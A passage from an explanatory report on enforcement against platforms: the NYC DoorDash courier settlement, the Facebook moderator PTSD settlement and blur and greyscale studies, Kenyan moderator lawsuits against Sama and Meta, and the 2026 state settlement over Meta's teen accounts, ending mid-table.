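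The largest enforcement action came in September 2026, when DoorDash agreed to pay $131.5 million for underpaying couriers or paying them late. Dozens of couriers had complained to DCWP, many with help from the Worker's Justice Project, and the department then searched DoorDash's pay data for more violations. More than 260,000 couriers will share over $115 million, according to the city's announcement, *Mayor Mamdani Wins Record $131.5 Million From DoorDash* (2026). *DoorDash to pay $131.5 million to delivery workers, admitting it 'screwed up'* (Wuthmann, 2026) reports that DoorDash puts the median payment at about $48. The company admitted "we screwed up" but called the mistakes unintentional.

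The injunctive terms may therefore matter more to most couriers than the money. DoorDash must give the city pay data every month for three years. DCWP is also working with the Worker's Justice Project and the Princeton-based Workers' Algorithm Observatory on software that will let couriers send the agency their trip and earnings records directly. The League of American Bicyclists has no comparable way to check how self-driving cars behave around cyclists.

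Enforcement still depends on who runs the city. Zohran Mamdani's administration negotiated the settlement. DoorDash had spent $1.4 million trying to stop him from becoming mayor, according to *DoorDash Spent $1.4 Million Trying to Stop Mamdani From Becoming Mayor* (Bose and Hanzlik-Barend, 2026).

### Closed accounts

The couriers' demand for protection from unfair termination remains the hardest to meet. In a field survey for DCWP's 2022 study, 16 percent said an app had deactivated their account, although the surveyors recruited some respondents at the Deliveristas' own events. When DCWP consulted on new rules in late 2025, it treated calls for legislation on deactivation as outside its scope. Its guidance from March 2026 says the courier laws set no requirements for deactivation except in cases of retaliation.

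Bryson (2026), in *NYC Delivery Worker Pay Raise Takes Effect as Apps Face $5M Settlement*, reports that a $5 million settlement with the city requires Uber Eats, Fantuan and HungryPanda to pay back wages and reopen the accounts of up to 10,000 couriers they wrongly removed in 2023 and 2024. But these city laws don't give couriers removed for suspected fraud the right to demand human review, which drivers in Europe have when software alone made the decision.

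## Facebook's content moderators in the United States

Like New York's couriers, most of the people who review posts for Facebook are not employees of the company they work for. Software removes much of what breaks the platform's rules, and content moderators judge the harder cases, which include beheadings, child abuse and torture. Lewitzka and Takarangi (2026) cite an estimate that moderators assess 700 to 2,000 items a day. In September 2018 a former moderator, Selena Scola, sued Facebook in California over the work's effects on her. The settlement provided money for thousands of moderators and set rules for how Facebook and its vendors must treat them.

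### The job and what it does to people

Facebook hired its American moderators through outsourcing vendors such as Cognizant, which ran sites in Phoenix and Tampa. Some earned as little as $28,800 a year, and Cognizant expected them to apply rules that kept changing with near-perfect accuracy, according to IPS News' *Facebook will pay $52 million in settlement with moderators who developed PTSD* (2020), which carried reporting by The Verge. Moderators also had to log their bathroom breaks, and auditors could raise or lower their quality scores, according to Input's *Facebook officially acknowledges the toll of content moderation on workers*.

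Several moderators told The Verge that doctors had diagnosed them with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). BBC Science Focus' *Content moderators pay a psychological toll to keep social media clean* points out that, according to the DSM-5, a standard psychiatric handbook, PTSD can result from indirect exposure to disturbing details as well as from surviving violence. Under the handbook's criteria, pictures and video count only if viewing them is part of the person's work.

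Moderators can't simply look away from a video, because judging it may mean pausing, rewinding and zooming in. Parts of it can later return as unwanted memories, which psychologists call *intrusions*. Frequent, distressing intrusions can worsen the other symptoms of PTSD, such as low mood and avoiding reminders of the images, and the distress helps keep the memories returning. Not all moderators become ill, and Das, Dang and Lease (2020) acknowledged in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* that nobody knew how common PTSD was among them.

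### A legal claim borrowed from pollution cases

Someone hurt at work in California normally claims through workers' compensation, an insurance system that pays for treatment and lost wages without requiring proof of fault. In exchange, the worker generally gives up the right to sue the employer. Under this system, the moderators would have had to file thousands of separate claims, none of which could have changed Facebook's review software.

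Their lead lawyer, Steven Williams, wanted to keep them out of that system. He explains in *Three Brave Content Moderators Take On Facebook On Behalf Of Thousands* that the legal team asked for *medical monitoring* instead. This remedy requires a company that has wrongly exposed people to a hazard to pay for tests that would catch an illness early. California's Supreme Court accepted the principle in 1993, in a case about chemicals that had leaked from a landfill into neighbors' wells. The moderators' lawyers in effect treated graphic images as a similar hazard.

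The approach also suited a class action, in which a few people sue for everyone in the same position. Moderators had widely varying illnesses, but all had faced the same kind of exposure and could ask for the same screening. Still, monitoring cases very rarely succeed, according to Williams.

Facebook had helped write industry safety standards for this kind of work, which made the plaintiffs' case easier. They asked the court to make Facebook meet those standards. A company that has endorsed a precaution can't easily argue later that it did not know of the danger or that the precaution is impractical. Baron saw the same weakness in companies with virtuous reputations, but here a judge could enforce the standards Facebook had endorsed.

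Mark Zuckerberg had also acknowledged the problem in a post, and the plaintiffs sought access to him. Williams believes Zuckerberg did not want to testify under oath. After the two sides had argued for some time, Facebook asked for settlement talks, which took a year. They announced a deal in May 2020, and the court gave final approval in July 2021. Because the case settled, no trial tested whether medical monitoring covers harm from images, and later plaintiffs got an encouraging example but no precedent.

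### Who got the money

The settlement covered people who had moderated content for Facebook's vendors in California, Arizona, Texas or Florida. Top Class Actions gives the qualifying period as September 15, 2015 to August 14, 2020. The fund stayed at $52 million while the number of people covered grew. IPS News reported 11,250 in May 2020, and PR Newswire's *Facebook To Pay $52 Million To Class Of Content Moderators* (2021) reported more than 14,000 by final approval.

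Every member was due at least $1,000. Those with a diagnosis linked to the work could get a further payment for treatment and, if enough money remained, damages of up to $50,000.

The maximum award is a little misleading. Paying $1,000 to each of 14,000 people uses $14 million, and the remaining $38 million would have covered only 760 maximum awards, even before legal fees and treatment. The $1,000 payment replaced medical monitoring. The parties intended people to spend some of it on their health but did not require it. Claims closed on March 14, 2022, so anyone whose symptoms appeared later could not claim for them.

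### What Facebook agreed to change

The injunctive terms apply to all moderation for Facebook in the United States, not just in the four states. The table combines the lawyers' announcements with reports from The Verge and from Allyn (2020) at NPR.

| Subject | What Facebook agreed to do or require of its vendors |
|---|---|
| Review tools | Mute audio and show video in black and white by default; let moderators blur images |
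| Rollout of the tools | Reach 80 percent of moderators by the end of 2020 and all of them in 2021 |
| Counseling | Weekly individual sessions with a licensed professional for people who regularly see graphic material, a session by the next working day for anyone who asks urgently, and monthly group therapy |
| Hiring | Screen applicants for emotional resilience |
| Opting out | Set guidelines for how a moderator can stop seeing a particular kind of content |
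| Complaints | Tell moderators about a Facebook hotline for reporting vendors that break the standards |

The counseling is probably the most expensive item. Das and colleagues cite a report that about 450 moderators in Austin shared five counselors in 2019. At that ratio, giving each moderator half an hour a week would have required 45 hours a week from each counselor.

Screening is harder to count as protection, because it changes who sees the images but not the images themselves. The lawyers did not announce any change to quality scores, cap on hours spent with graphic material or move to hire moderators directly. Direct hiring was the main demand of *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (Barrett, 2020), a New York University report published a month after the deal.

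On the other hand, the terms don't depend on any one vendor, because Facebook has to impose them on whichever vendor it uses. Cognizant had already left the business and closed its sites by the time the parties settled, so a promise from Cognizant would have had no effect. The terms therefore address one way a safety change can be lost in a reorganization.

Enforcement is much weaker. The lawyers announced no end date for the terms and no outside inspector. California courts can enforce class settlements they have approved, but a judge will act only if someone brings a violation to court. The hotline belongs to Facebook, so moderators who use it are reporting a vendor to the company that hired it.

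A little evidence suggests that the tools have lasted. Lewitzka and Takarangi cite a 2024 page on which Facebook's parent, Meta, still offered moderators blurring and greyscale. Meta describes these as options and explains little about how moderators use them. A recent survey of moderators, not limited to Meta's, found that access to such tools varies.

### How much the lawsuit caused

Facebook had begun some of these changes before it settled. In May 2019 it gave moderators a settings panel for blurring images and video and muting sound, according to Das and colleagues. That was eight months after Scola sued, but only three months after The Verge published its first investigation of the Phoenix site. Microsoft had released a video moderation tool with blurring and black-and-white settings that January, so the idea was already public.

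The lawsuit and press coverage probably both led to the first version of the tools. The later rollout deadlines, the counseling requirements and the court's power to enforce them are much more clearly due to the lawsuit. Facebook might have kept improving conditions voluntarily, but it had no obvious reason to make binding commitments unless someone was suing.

### Do greyscale and blurring help?

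The lawyers presented the tools as making the work safer. Researchers have since tested greyscale and blurring on still images, with discouraging results.

*Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers* describes the first trial. Karunakaran and Ramakrishan changed the images that real moderators saw in live review queues at Google, where both researchers worked. Das and colleagues instead recruited online workers, who judged nine images each and then answered questions about their mood and exhaustion. Some saw images with a fixed blur. Others could adjust the blur with a slider, click to clear a small area permanently, or hover the mouse to clear one briefly.

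Lewitzka and Takarangi's team ran two experiments in which online workers reviewed 32 images, 24 of them disturbing. The participants then read dull science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came back to mind. Of the three studies, only this one measured such intrusions.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect on well-being | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
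| Karunakaran and Ramakrishan: two weeks of normal images, then two weeks of altered ones | 76 moderators for greyscale, 37 for blur | Greyscale improved positive mood and blur worsened it; neither changed negative mood | Moderators using greyscale still caught the most extreme images |
| Das and colleagues: no blur, fixed blur or adjustable blur | Online workers, in groups of roughly 30 to 40 | 18 percent of the hover group expected the work to drain them emotionally, against 40 percent with no blur and 51 percent in the click group | Fixed blur cut it by 12 percentage points at medium strength and 27 at high strength; adjustable blur made little difference |
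| Lewitzka and Takarangi, first study: random assignment to normal, greyscale or blurred images | 309 online workers | No significant difference in mood, anxiety or intrusions | About 13.5 of 14 clear violations spotted in every group |
| Lewitzka and Takarangi, second study: participants chose the format | 365 online workers | No improvement; 8.8 intrusions on average with altered images and 9.2 without | About 13.6 of 14 in every group |

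Random assignment makes the 2026 results more convincing than Google's. Google's moderators knew that their images had changed and may have expected to feel better. In the second of the 2026 studies, two thirds of the people who chose greyscale believed it had softened the images, yet their mood, anxiety and intrusions were no better than those of people who saw full color. A company that only asked its moderators whether the tool helped would therefore overestimate its benefit.

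Still, the 2026 studies don't prove that the tools are useless. In the first one, greyscale images led to an estimated 13 percent more intrusions than normal images, but the margin of error ran from 25 percent fewer to 69 percent more, which is easily wide enough to include a modest benefit. The participants also spent only about half an hour on the whole study, while a moderator does the job for months.

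The studies appear to disagree about accuracy, but they set the task up differently. Lewitzka and Takarangi's team chose a blur light enough for people to recognize the contents. In the first study, they also excluded anyone who missed more than three of the images used to check accuracy. Those were all images that nearly everyone agreed broke the rules, so the team's finding applies to obvious cases. Accuracy could well suffer with a heavier blur or with the borderline images that take up so much of a moderator's day.

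Adjustable blur looks like the most promising version, and Das and colleagues recommend the hover design. But Google's moderators could also hover to see the original image, and they found blurring irritating after two weeks. Das and colleagues' study used nine images, which may be too few for participants to become irritated.

Moderators also have a practical reason to switch the filters off. When participants in the second 2026 study could choose, 70 percent took the unaltered images, and half of those said they wanted to judge accurately. These participants had no job at stake, so a moderator whose quality score depends on spotting a small wound or a blurry weapon has much more reason to want a clear view. The settlement's publicized terms did not change this scoring.

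None of these experiments tested muted audio or counseling, which may be the better parts of the deal. Muting removes screams without hiding any of the picture, although moderators sometimes need the sound to judge a video.

### YouTube and TikTok

The settlement encouraged similar claims. Williams's firm sued YouTube in 2020 on behalf of a former moderator and her co-workers. In 2022 a court gave preliminary approval to a settlement of about $4.3 million in cash, plus injunctive relief in the form of changes to working conditions, with an estimated value of about $3.9 million. The cash portion was about a twelfth the size of Facebook's settlement.

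The firm sued TikTok in 2022, and that case was still unresolved when Williams wrote about it in 2023. Two settlements from three lawsuits is a good record for such an unusual claim. The same firm brought all three, which shows how much this approach depends on a few lawyers willing to take the risk.

### Is a class action organizing?

Former moderators Scola, Erin Elder and Gabriel Ramos represented more than 14,000 people in the Facebook case. Most of the others never had to do anything, because in a class action for damages, people who fit the court's definition belong to the class unless they opt out. Class members can object to a settlement, but they don't elect the lawyers or vote on the terms. The Deliveristas in New York, by contrast, drew up their own demands and mobilized thousands of people to support them.

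Moderators would have found it hard to do the same. Williams describes short-term contracts, low pay and nondisclosure agreements that barred many of them from discussing their work publicly. They were also spread across several vendors and states, which would have weakened any strike. A lawsuit needed only a few people willing to be named, and it allowed their lawyers to demand information from Facebook itself.

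So a class action can stand in for organizing when people can't easily organize. But it is harder to keep the changes in place afterward, because a class has no office, staff, or members' meetings where someone could report that counseling sessions had stopped. The Worker's Justice Project was still helping couriers file complaints five years after New York passed its courier laws, but nobody appears to play that role for Facebook's American moderators. Moderators who started after August 14, 2020 were never part of the class, though the lawyers said the settlement would protect future moderators too.

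### Moderation by AI

There may soon be few moderators left to protect. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would rely less on outside vendors as AI took over more enforcement, including repetitive reviews of graphic content. Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) reports that AI was doing half of the company's content review by June. Its headline somewhat overstates the plan by referring to staff. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, reports a target for AI to do more than 90 percent of the review work for certain formats by the end of the year.

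The cuts have reached both Meta and its vendors. In May, Meta announced 8,000 job losses, including some in the teams that deal with platform abuse, according to APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*. Accenture is cutting 950 Meta-related jobs in Lisbon by January, according to Seyfferth's *Accenture streicht 950 Stellen für Meta in Portugal* (2026). Neither Meta nor its vendors appear to have published a figure for moderators in the United States, so it is hard to tell how many people the settlement still covers.

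For the people who would otherwise have watched the videos, this change improves safety more than any filter, although many of them lose their jobs. The lawsuit played no obvious part in the change, which Meta presents as a way to catch more violations with fewer mistakes.

Some people will still have to view graphic material. Meta plans to keep human reviewers for its riskiest decisions, such as reports to the police, and to have experts train and evaluate the AI. Das and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that software learns to recognize graphic images from examples that people have viewed and labeled. It isn't clear that a contractor labeling such images for an AI system would count as a content moderation operation under the settlement. If Meta sends that work abroad, the settlement's terms won't apply, just as they never applied to Facebook's moderators in Kenya.

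## Facebook's content moderators in Kenya

Sama, an outsourcing vendor based in San Francisco, began labeling data for Facebook in 2017. By 2019 its Nairobi office was also moderating Facebook posts from across Africa, according to Tech-ish. That year Daniel Motaung, a South African moderator there, led more than 100 colleagues in an attempt to organize, and Sama fired him. He sued Sama and Facebook's parent company, Meta, in 2022, and more than 180 other moderators sued in 2023.

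Kenyan judges have sided with the moderators on most of the questions decided so far, but there is little public evidence that working conditions improved as a result. The moderators lost their jobs in 2023, and Sama is now closing down.

### An organizer loses his job

Sama called itself an "ethical AI" company. *The poverty of ethical AI* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a pioneer of *impact sourcing*, the practice of hiring disadvantaged people at outsourcing centers to reduce poverty. Some of its recruits came from Nairobi's informal settlements. Digital-rights researcher Grace Mutung'u told Coda Story (2023) that young people hired there had described the job to her as a dream come true.

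Motaung and other workers gave TIME a very different account in February 2022. They described widespread trauma, union busting and pay as low as $1.50 an hour, according to MediaWell, a site run by the Social Science Research Council. Sama confirmed to Coda Story that moderators took home between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour, which is compatible with its statement in The Christian Science Monitor's *'They should care about us'* that its salaries were four times the local minimum wage. Several moderators reported earning about $414 a month, or $5,000 a year, roughly a sixth of the lowest salary reported for Facebook's American moderators.

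Complaining was risky for many of the moderators. Facebook needed people who spoke the languages of other African countries, so Sama employed migrants and refugees, some of whom needed the job to stay in Kenya legally. One Ethiopian moderator had been in prison in his home country, where his jailers tortured him. Kauna Malgwi, who reviewed posts in Hausa, said she had signed an agreement under which she could face legal consequences if she told anyone she was reviewing Facebook content.

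Motaung filed his suit in May 2022 with help from Nzili and Sumbi Advocates, a Kenyan law firm, and Foxglove, a British nonprofit. He accused the companies of human trafficking, irregular pay, union busting and inadequate mental health care, and wanted Kenyan moderators to get the kind of support Facebook offered in other countries. Mersie (2022) reported that his demands were more detailed and wide-ranging than those in earlier cases, and that Sama had previously denied paying people unfairly or providing inadequate mental health benefits. A month after he filed, lawyers for both companies asked the court to stop him from talking to the press. About 80 nonprofits publicly supported him.

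Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it because it was incorporated in the United States and Ireland. In February 2023 Justice Jacob Gakeri refused to remove Meta from the case. According to an overview of the Kenyan suits by Nothias, a researcher at New York University, the judge was partly persuaded by the argument that Meta offers its products to Kenyans and earns advertising revenue in Kenya.

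### The Nairobi hub closes

By the time of that ruling, the moderators already knew their jobs were ending. Accounts differ on who made the decision. Nothias writes that Meta decided in January 2023 to close the hub, while DW's *Kenya* (2023) reports that Sama withdrew from content moderation for what it called economic reasons. More than 200 people lost their jobs. Majorel, a Luxembourg company, took over the work.

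The dismissed moderators say Majorel would not hire them. According to their lawsuit, as summarized by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Majorel told its recruiters, on Meta's instructions, to avoid anyone from Sama. The moderators also argued that the redundancies were punishment for organizing and speaking up. The group had 183 members when it sued in March 2023, and press reports now put it at 187.

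The evidence for a blacklist is stronger than the evidence about why the hub closed. Foxglove says that text messages from recruiters revealed the blacklist, and a judge later ordered the companies not to operate one. The hub closed eight months after Motaung sued, which is suggestive, but a vendor facing a lawsuit and bad publicity could also have decided that the contract was no longer profitable.

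### One union for several vendors

In May 2023 more than 150 moderators in Kenya who had reviewed material for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted to form the African Content Moderators Union. The Communications Workers' Union of Kenya supported the effort.

A union at a single vendor would have had little leverage, since Facebook could respond to a strike by sending the posts elsewhere. The vendor also has limited room to bargain, because it can allow longer breaks but has to fund psychiatric care or higher wages out of what its client pays. By organizing across vendors, the founders at least let someone who moved from Sama to Majorel stay in the same union.

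The organizers had little money or job security. One of them, James Oyange, had worked for Majorel until it declined to renew his contract that April, which he believed was because he had spoken up about pay and conditions. Others were migrants who might not be able to stay in Kenya long enough to see the campaign through. In October 2023, Coda Story reported that Kenya's labor office had still not registered the union. In the 2024 documentary *Data Workers Organizing*, union co-founder Richard Mathenge called for living wages, transparent recruitment and industry-wide labor standards. No collective agreement with Meta or any of its vendors appears to have followed.

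Researchers disagree about what would help most. Paul Barrett, whose 2020 report called for direct hiring, told Coda Story that even a court victory would not restructure the industry. Sarah Roberts, who wrote a book about moderators, thought collective bargaining was the only way to change the work. The two proposals may depend on each other, since a union of direct employees could bargain with the company that sets the budget.

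### The orders of June 2023

On June 2, 2023, Justice Byram Ongaya of the Employment and Labour Relations Court issued interim orders, which are meant to protect the parties until a trial decides the case. He held that Meta, not Sama, was the moderators' "true employer". The moderators worked in Meta's software and had to meet the company's performance and accuracy targets.

If the trial court confirms that Meta is the moderators' employer, Meta will still have a duty to protect them if it replaces Sama with another vendor, such as Majorel. Foxglove's *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* calls the decision probably the first of its kind in the world and lists the court's other orders.

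| What the judge ordered | What is publicly known about the result |
|---|---|
| Meta and Sama must keep the moderators' jobs open and pay them until the trial | The moderators said nobody paid them, and the court declined to punish the companies |
| The companies must provide proper psychological and medical care in place of "wellness counselling" | No public record shows that they did |
| Meta may not blacklist Sama's former moderators from working for Majorel | No report describes Majorel taking the group on |
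| Government agencies must study the health risks of moderation and recommend reforms to the court | Occupational safety officials have filed evidence, but no reform appears to have resulted |

The order on care addressed a central issue in the dispute, which was whether the counseling both vendors already offered was adequate. Meta said it required its contractors to provide on-site support from trained practitioners. Sama said its counselors were qualified and licensed, and Majorel said it offered psychological support around the clock. But a former Sama moderator said the company's counselors had too little training for what his colleagues were going through. A woman who reviewed TikTok videos for Majorel stopped going to individual sessions after her manager brought up something she had told the therapist in confidence.

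Doctors have since diagnosed more than 140 former moderators in Kenya with severe post-traumatic stress disorder, generalized anxiety disorder or major depression, according to The Standard's *The human cost of keeping social media clean*. News Central's *Former Facebook Moderators in Kenya Sue Over Mental Health* reported that a psychiatrist who examined a group of them found many "still in a precarious emotional state" about a year after they stopped the work. These findings suggest that the care the judge ordered was badly needed, but they can't show how common illness is among moderators in general, since people who are unwell have more reason to come forward.

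### Three more years in court

In August 2023 the two sides agreed to mediation under Willy Mutunga, a former chief justice of Kenya, and had 21 days to reach a deal. The talks collapsed in October. DW reports that the moderators rejected an offer as too low. Their lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, said the companies kept asking for more time and then refusing to take responsibility. Both accounts could be true. Because the talks were confidential, outsiders can't judge how reasonable the offer was.

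The moderators then asked the court to hold the companies in contempt for not paying them. In December 2023 a different judge, Mathews Nduma Nderi, refused. He found that Meta had not "deliberately and contemptuously" breached the order, because the companies had taken steps they believed to be lawful. The order to pay remained in force but carried no penalty. By contrast, a Dutch court charged Uber for every day it delayed explaining to two drivers why it had dismissed them.

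Meta also appealed on jurisdiction and lost in September 2024. The Associated Press article *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* described the moderators' suit as the first known challenge of its kind outside the United States. It took the moderators more than a year to win this ruling, which settled only where the case would be heard.

Nderi was due to rule in both cases on February 12, 2026, but the court postponed the decision. One moderator, Kiana Monique Arendse, said the long fight had made it harder for her to find work and support her family, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026).

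Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* reports that in April the court ordered Laura O'Hanlon, a Meta director, to face cross-examination about a sworn statement she filed for the company. The moderators dispute her claims that Meta took no part in hiring or dismissing them and that its moderation system did not include surveillance features. Much of the argument over who employed them depends on those two points. The court also ordered testimony from several people who had filed statements for Sama, and it refused Sama's request to dismiss Motaung's amended claim.

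The order could have more effect than the earlier rulings because it exposes Meta to questions about how it ran the hub. Facebook's American moderators did not reach that stage because their case ended in a $52 million settlement. But as of early December 2026, four and a half years after Motaung sued, no court appears to have ruled on the substance of the Kenyan claims.

### Labeling data for AI

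After it stopped moderating content, Sama concentrated on *data labeling*, in which workers describe or sort images, text and video so that software can learn from them. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) distinguishes people who do this as employees of an outsourcing company from those who find small paid tasks on a website and have no employment contract.

Some of this work is much like moderation. TIME reported in January 2023 that Sama had paid workers less than $2 an hour to label passages about violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI, which used the labeled passages to train a filter for such material in ChatGPT. Sama ended that work early, in February 2022. Mathenge, who helped found the moderators' union, was a data annotator and team leader at Sama.

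Labelers also have their own group, the Data Labelers Association. Its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, used to spend eight hours a day annotating pornography frame by frame for an AI data company, then worked a second job posing as a chatbot for people looking for intimacy. He told Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, that he developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress. The association is campaigning for better pay and benefits, mental health services and an end to harsh nondisclosure agreements. In February 2026 it held one of its largest events, in a Nairobi park, to sign up members. No public evidence so far connects the association to a change at an AI company.

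Its demand about secrecy could also protect people outside the industry. In early 2026 two Swedish newspapers, working with the journalist Naipanoi Lepapa, reported that Sama's workers in Nairobi were labeling footage from Meta's smart glasses. According to HapaKenya (2026), the footage included people in the bathroom, bank card details and pornography. If the workers had kept quiet, the people recorded would have had little chance of finding out who was watching them.

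About a month later, Meta ended the contract. On April 16, Sama announced that it was laying off 1,108 people, who had six days' notice, according to *Kenyan firm sacks more than 1,000 workers after losing Meta contract* (Booth, 2026). Sama said that it paid living wages and full benefits and had always offered medical cover and on-site counseling, Citizen Digital reported in *Samasource to fire 1,108 employees*. Sama also promised the dismissed workers counseling and help with the transition.

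Meta may have dropped Sama because of the reports. The timing fits, but Meta had already announced that it would rely less on outside vendors for moderation. Ending the contract is weak evidence that Meta's practices became safer. It stopped these workers from seeing the footage, but it does not show whether Meta changed what its glasses send for labeling, or whether workers elsewhere now see the same kind of material.

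The layoffs also limited the value of an earlier attempt at consultation. In 2023 Sama invited Fairwork, an Oxford-based research project, to assess its working conditions, and Fairwork (2025) published a follow-up in December 2025. Four months later, more than a thousand Sama workers had lost their jobs and could no longer benefit from any improvements the company had made.

In August 2026, 30 former workers filed a new suit against Meta, seeking 3.6 billion shillings, or 120 million each. Muthoni (2026) reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that their grievances cover both moderation and training AI on footage from the glasses.

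### How a company can move the work

The events in Nairobi show how a technology company can end up free of an organized workforce without ever dismissing an organizer itself.

1. The company hires a vendor, and the vendor hires the workers. On paper, the workers have no contract with the company whose product they keep running.
2. Some of them start to organize. The vendor can dismiss the leaders, as Sama dismissed Motaung, and the company can say it had no part in the decision.
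3. If the complaints continue, the company ends the contract or the vendor gives it up. The vendor then lets everyone go as redundant, which is easier to defend in court than firing people for joining a union.
4. A new vendor recruits for the same work. If it avoids the old vendor's staff, as the moderators say Majorel did, the people who know how to organize are no longer in the building.
5. The company can also pick a vendor in another country, where a union would have to register again and lawyers would have to start from the beginning in a different legal system.

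The Guardian reported in April 2025 that Majorel was employing Facebook moderators in Accra, Ghana, and that lawyers were preparing claims there over psychological harm, similar to the claims in Kenya.

This could have happened without Meta planning it. *Labor Power and the Role of Subcontracting in the AI Economy* (Ahmad, 2026) argues that companies deliberately organize work this way, and calls it the "outsourcing maze", a South African journalist's phrase. A milder explanation is that companies outsource to save money and stay flexible, and that weaker unions are a side effect. A group deciding how to organize faces the same risk under either explanation, though a court deciding whether the moderators suffered retaliation has to choose between them.

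A company can switch vendors more easily when it already uses several. SOMO, a Dutch research group, linked Google and Microsoft to 15 data-work vendors each. A vendor usually has fewer alternatives. Sama's other clients included Google, Microsoft and Ford, but none was ready to take on the people who had worked for Meta, according to WeeTracker's *How Losing One Client Suddenly Collapsed 1000+ Jobs In Kenya’s AI Hub*.

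Established unions do not necessarily prevent mass layoffs. In 2025 the Canadian company Telus cut 2,062 jobs in Barcelona after its moderation contract with Meta ended. The main unions negotiated a redundancy package, which is more than Sama's moderators got, but they did not save the jobs. The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reports that more than half of the affected workers had already begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination. A smaller union, FIST, is asking a court to cancel the layoffs, which it says were retaliation.

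Leaving a country does not necessarily end a lawsuit there. In a separate case, two Ethiopians and a Kenyan rights group accuse Meta of amplifying hate speech during the war in Tigray. Kenya's High Court agreed to hear the case because the Nairobi hub was open when they filed in December 2022 (Gathimba, 2026, *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*). Sama stopped the work three months later, but the case continues. A new plaintiff could not rely on the hub, but could still use the argument that succeeded in Motaung's case, which Meta could escape only if it stopped selling advertising in Kenya.

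### Calls for regulation

In November 2026 a Kenyan group called The Oversight Lab demanded compensation for data workers, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports the group's argument that workers can currently pursue only a contractor, not the company that benefits from their work.

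Gathimba argues that the Kenyan government wants outsourcing jobs so much that it has in effect taken Meta's side. Kings Korodi, who co-founded a Nairobi group for data workers, similarly told Tech Policy Press that officials lag behind on labor protection because they want to attract investment. Their concern is legitimate. If Kenya alone made clients responsible for their vendors' workers, some clients would probably go elsewhere, and workers could lose their jobs, as 1,108 people at Sama did in April. Margarida Silva, who researched the industry for SOMO, puts the responsibility on the technology companies, which could use their power over vendors to insist on good conditions wherever the work is done.

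On November 9, Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that Sama was winding down and selling its assets, so the company will not be operating under any new rules. Sama blamed the lawsuits in its letter to creditors, although losing its largest client seven months earlier must have done at least as much damage. If the sale leaves too little to compensate the moderators, they will need the court to confirm that Meta was their employer.

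## Parents, state attorneys general and Meta's teenage accounts

American parents who believed Instagram and Facebook were harming their children had the support of *state attorneys general*, the states' chief legal officers, who can sue a company on the public's behalf. These were stronger allies than Kenya's moderators had. In August 2026, eight days into a trial in Oakland, California, Meta settled with nearly every state and agreed to change how both apps work for anyone under 18.

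### What parents asked for

Fairplay, a nonprofit that campaigns for children's safety online, lobbied Congress for the Kids Online Safety Act alongside Parents for Safe Online Spaces, a group of bereaved families. The bill would have required platforms to take reasonable care that their design did not harm minors, and to give minors the strongest protections by default. Common Sense Media, which rates films and games for families, also supported it. At a Senate hearing in January 2024, parents held up photographs of their dead children, and Mark Zuckerberg turned and apologized to them. The Senate passed the bill by 91 votes to 3 that July, but the House did not vote on it that year.

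Other families also sued, and individuals and school districts have brought thousands of cases, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). The campaign group Tech Oversight Project (2026) noted that TikTok and Snap settled the first test case before trial. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found the remaining defendants, Meta and YouTube, negligent and awarded $6 million. The verdict showed that platforms could lose such cases, but damages do not require a company to change its product.

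### From leaked research to a trial

The states' case against Meta began with documents leaked by former employee Frances Haugen. The Wall Street Journal used them to report in 2021 that the company knew Instagram could harm teenagers' mental health and body image. Attorneys general from both parties then investigated, according to Newsday, and the states sued in October 2023. They accused Meta of designing its apps to encourage compulsive use, misleading the public about the risks, and collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' permission.

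States have an advantage over families in this kind of lawsuit. A family has to persuade a jury that Instagram caused a particular child's illness. A state that alleges deception mainly has to prove that the company misled people, and it can seek a penalty for each violation. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found 75,000 violations by Meta and imposed $375 million in penalties, or $5,000 each. In Oakland, four states were seeking about $200 billion. Some states have also tried this approach against OpenAI.

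The lawsuit also gave the states access to Meta's internal records. Platformer's *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures* quotes their allegation that Zuckerberg had received a report on four million Instagram users under 13. A former Instagram data scientist, George Volichenko, testified that only 0.165 percent of teenagers had turned on a feature prompting them to take a break. He said his manager told him not to worry, because the team existed partly to protect the company against upcoming lawsuits. If so, the threat of litigation had already led Meta to build safety tools without ensuring that many teenagers used them.

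EPIC's lawyer credits the settlement to years of pressure from "advocates, families, and Attorneys General". *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, pointed to the evidence emerging at trial and to pending legislation in California. Parents' groups can claim some credit for the legislative threat. They also gave attorneys general, most of whom have to win elections, a good reason to pursue the case. But the investigation followed the leak, and no public evidence shows that a parents' group prompted it. The states might have sued even without pressure from parents, but their case would have been much weaker without the leaked documents.

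### What Meta must change

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed the settlement on August 26, the day the parties filed it. Her signature made it a *consent judgment*, a court order whose terms both sides have accepted. Meta denies wrongdoing. The table draws on PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026), which examines the signed agreement. The general deadline for changes is six months after the settlement took effect, though some have their own dates.

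| Change for users under 18 | How it works | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram combined | Default; only a parent can raise it | Late February 2027 |
| No access from midnight to 6 a.m. | Default; only a parent can lift it | Late February 2027 |
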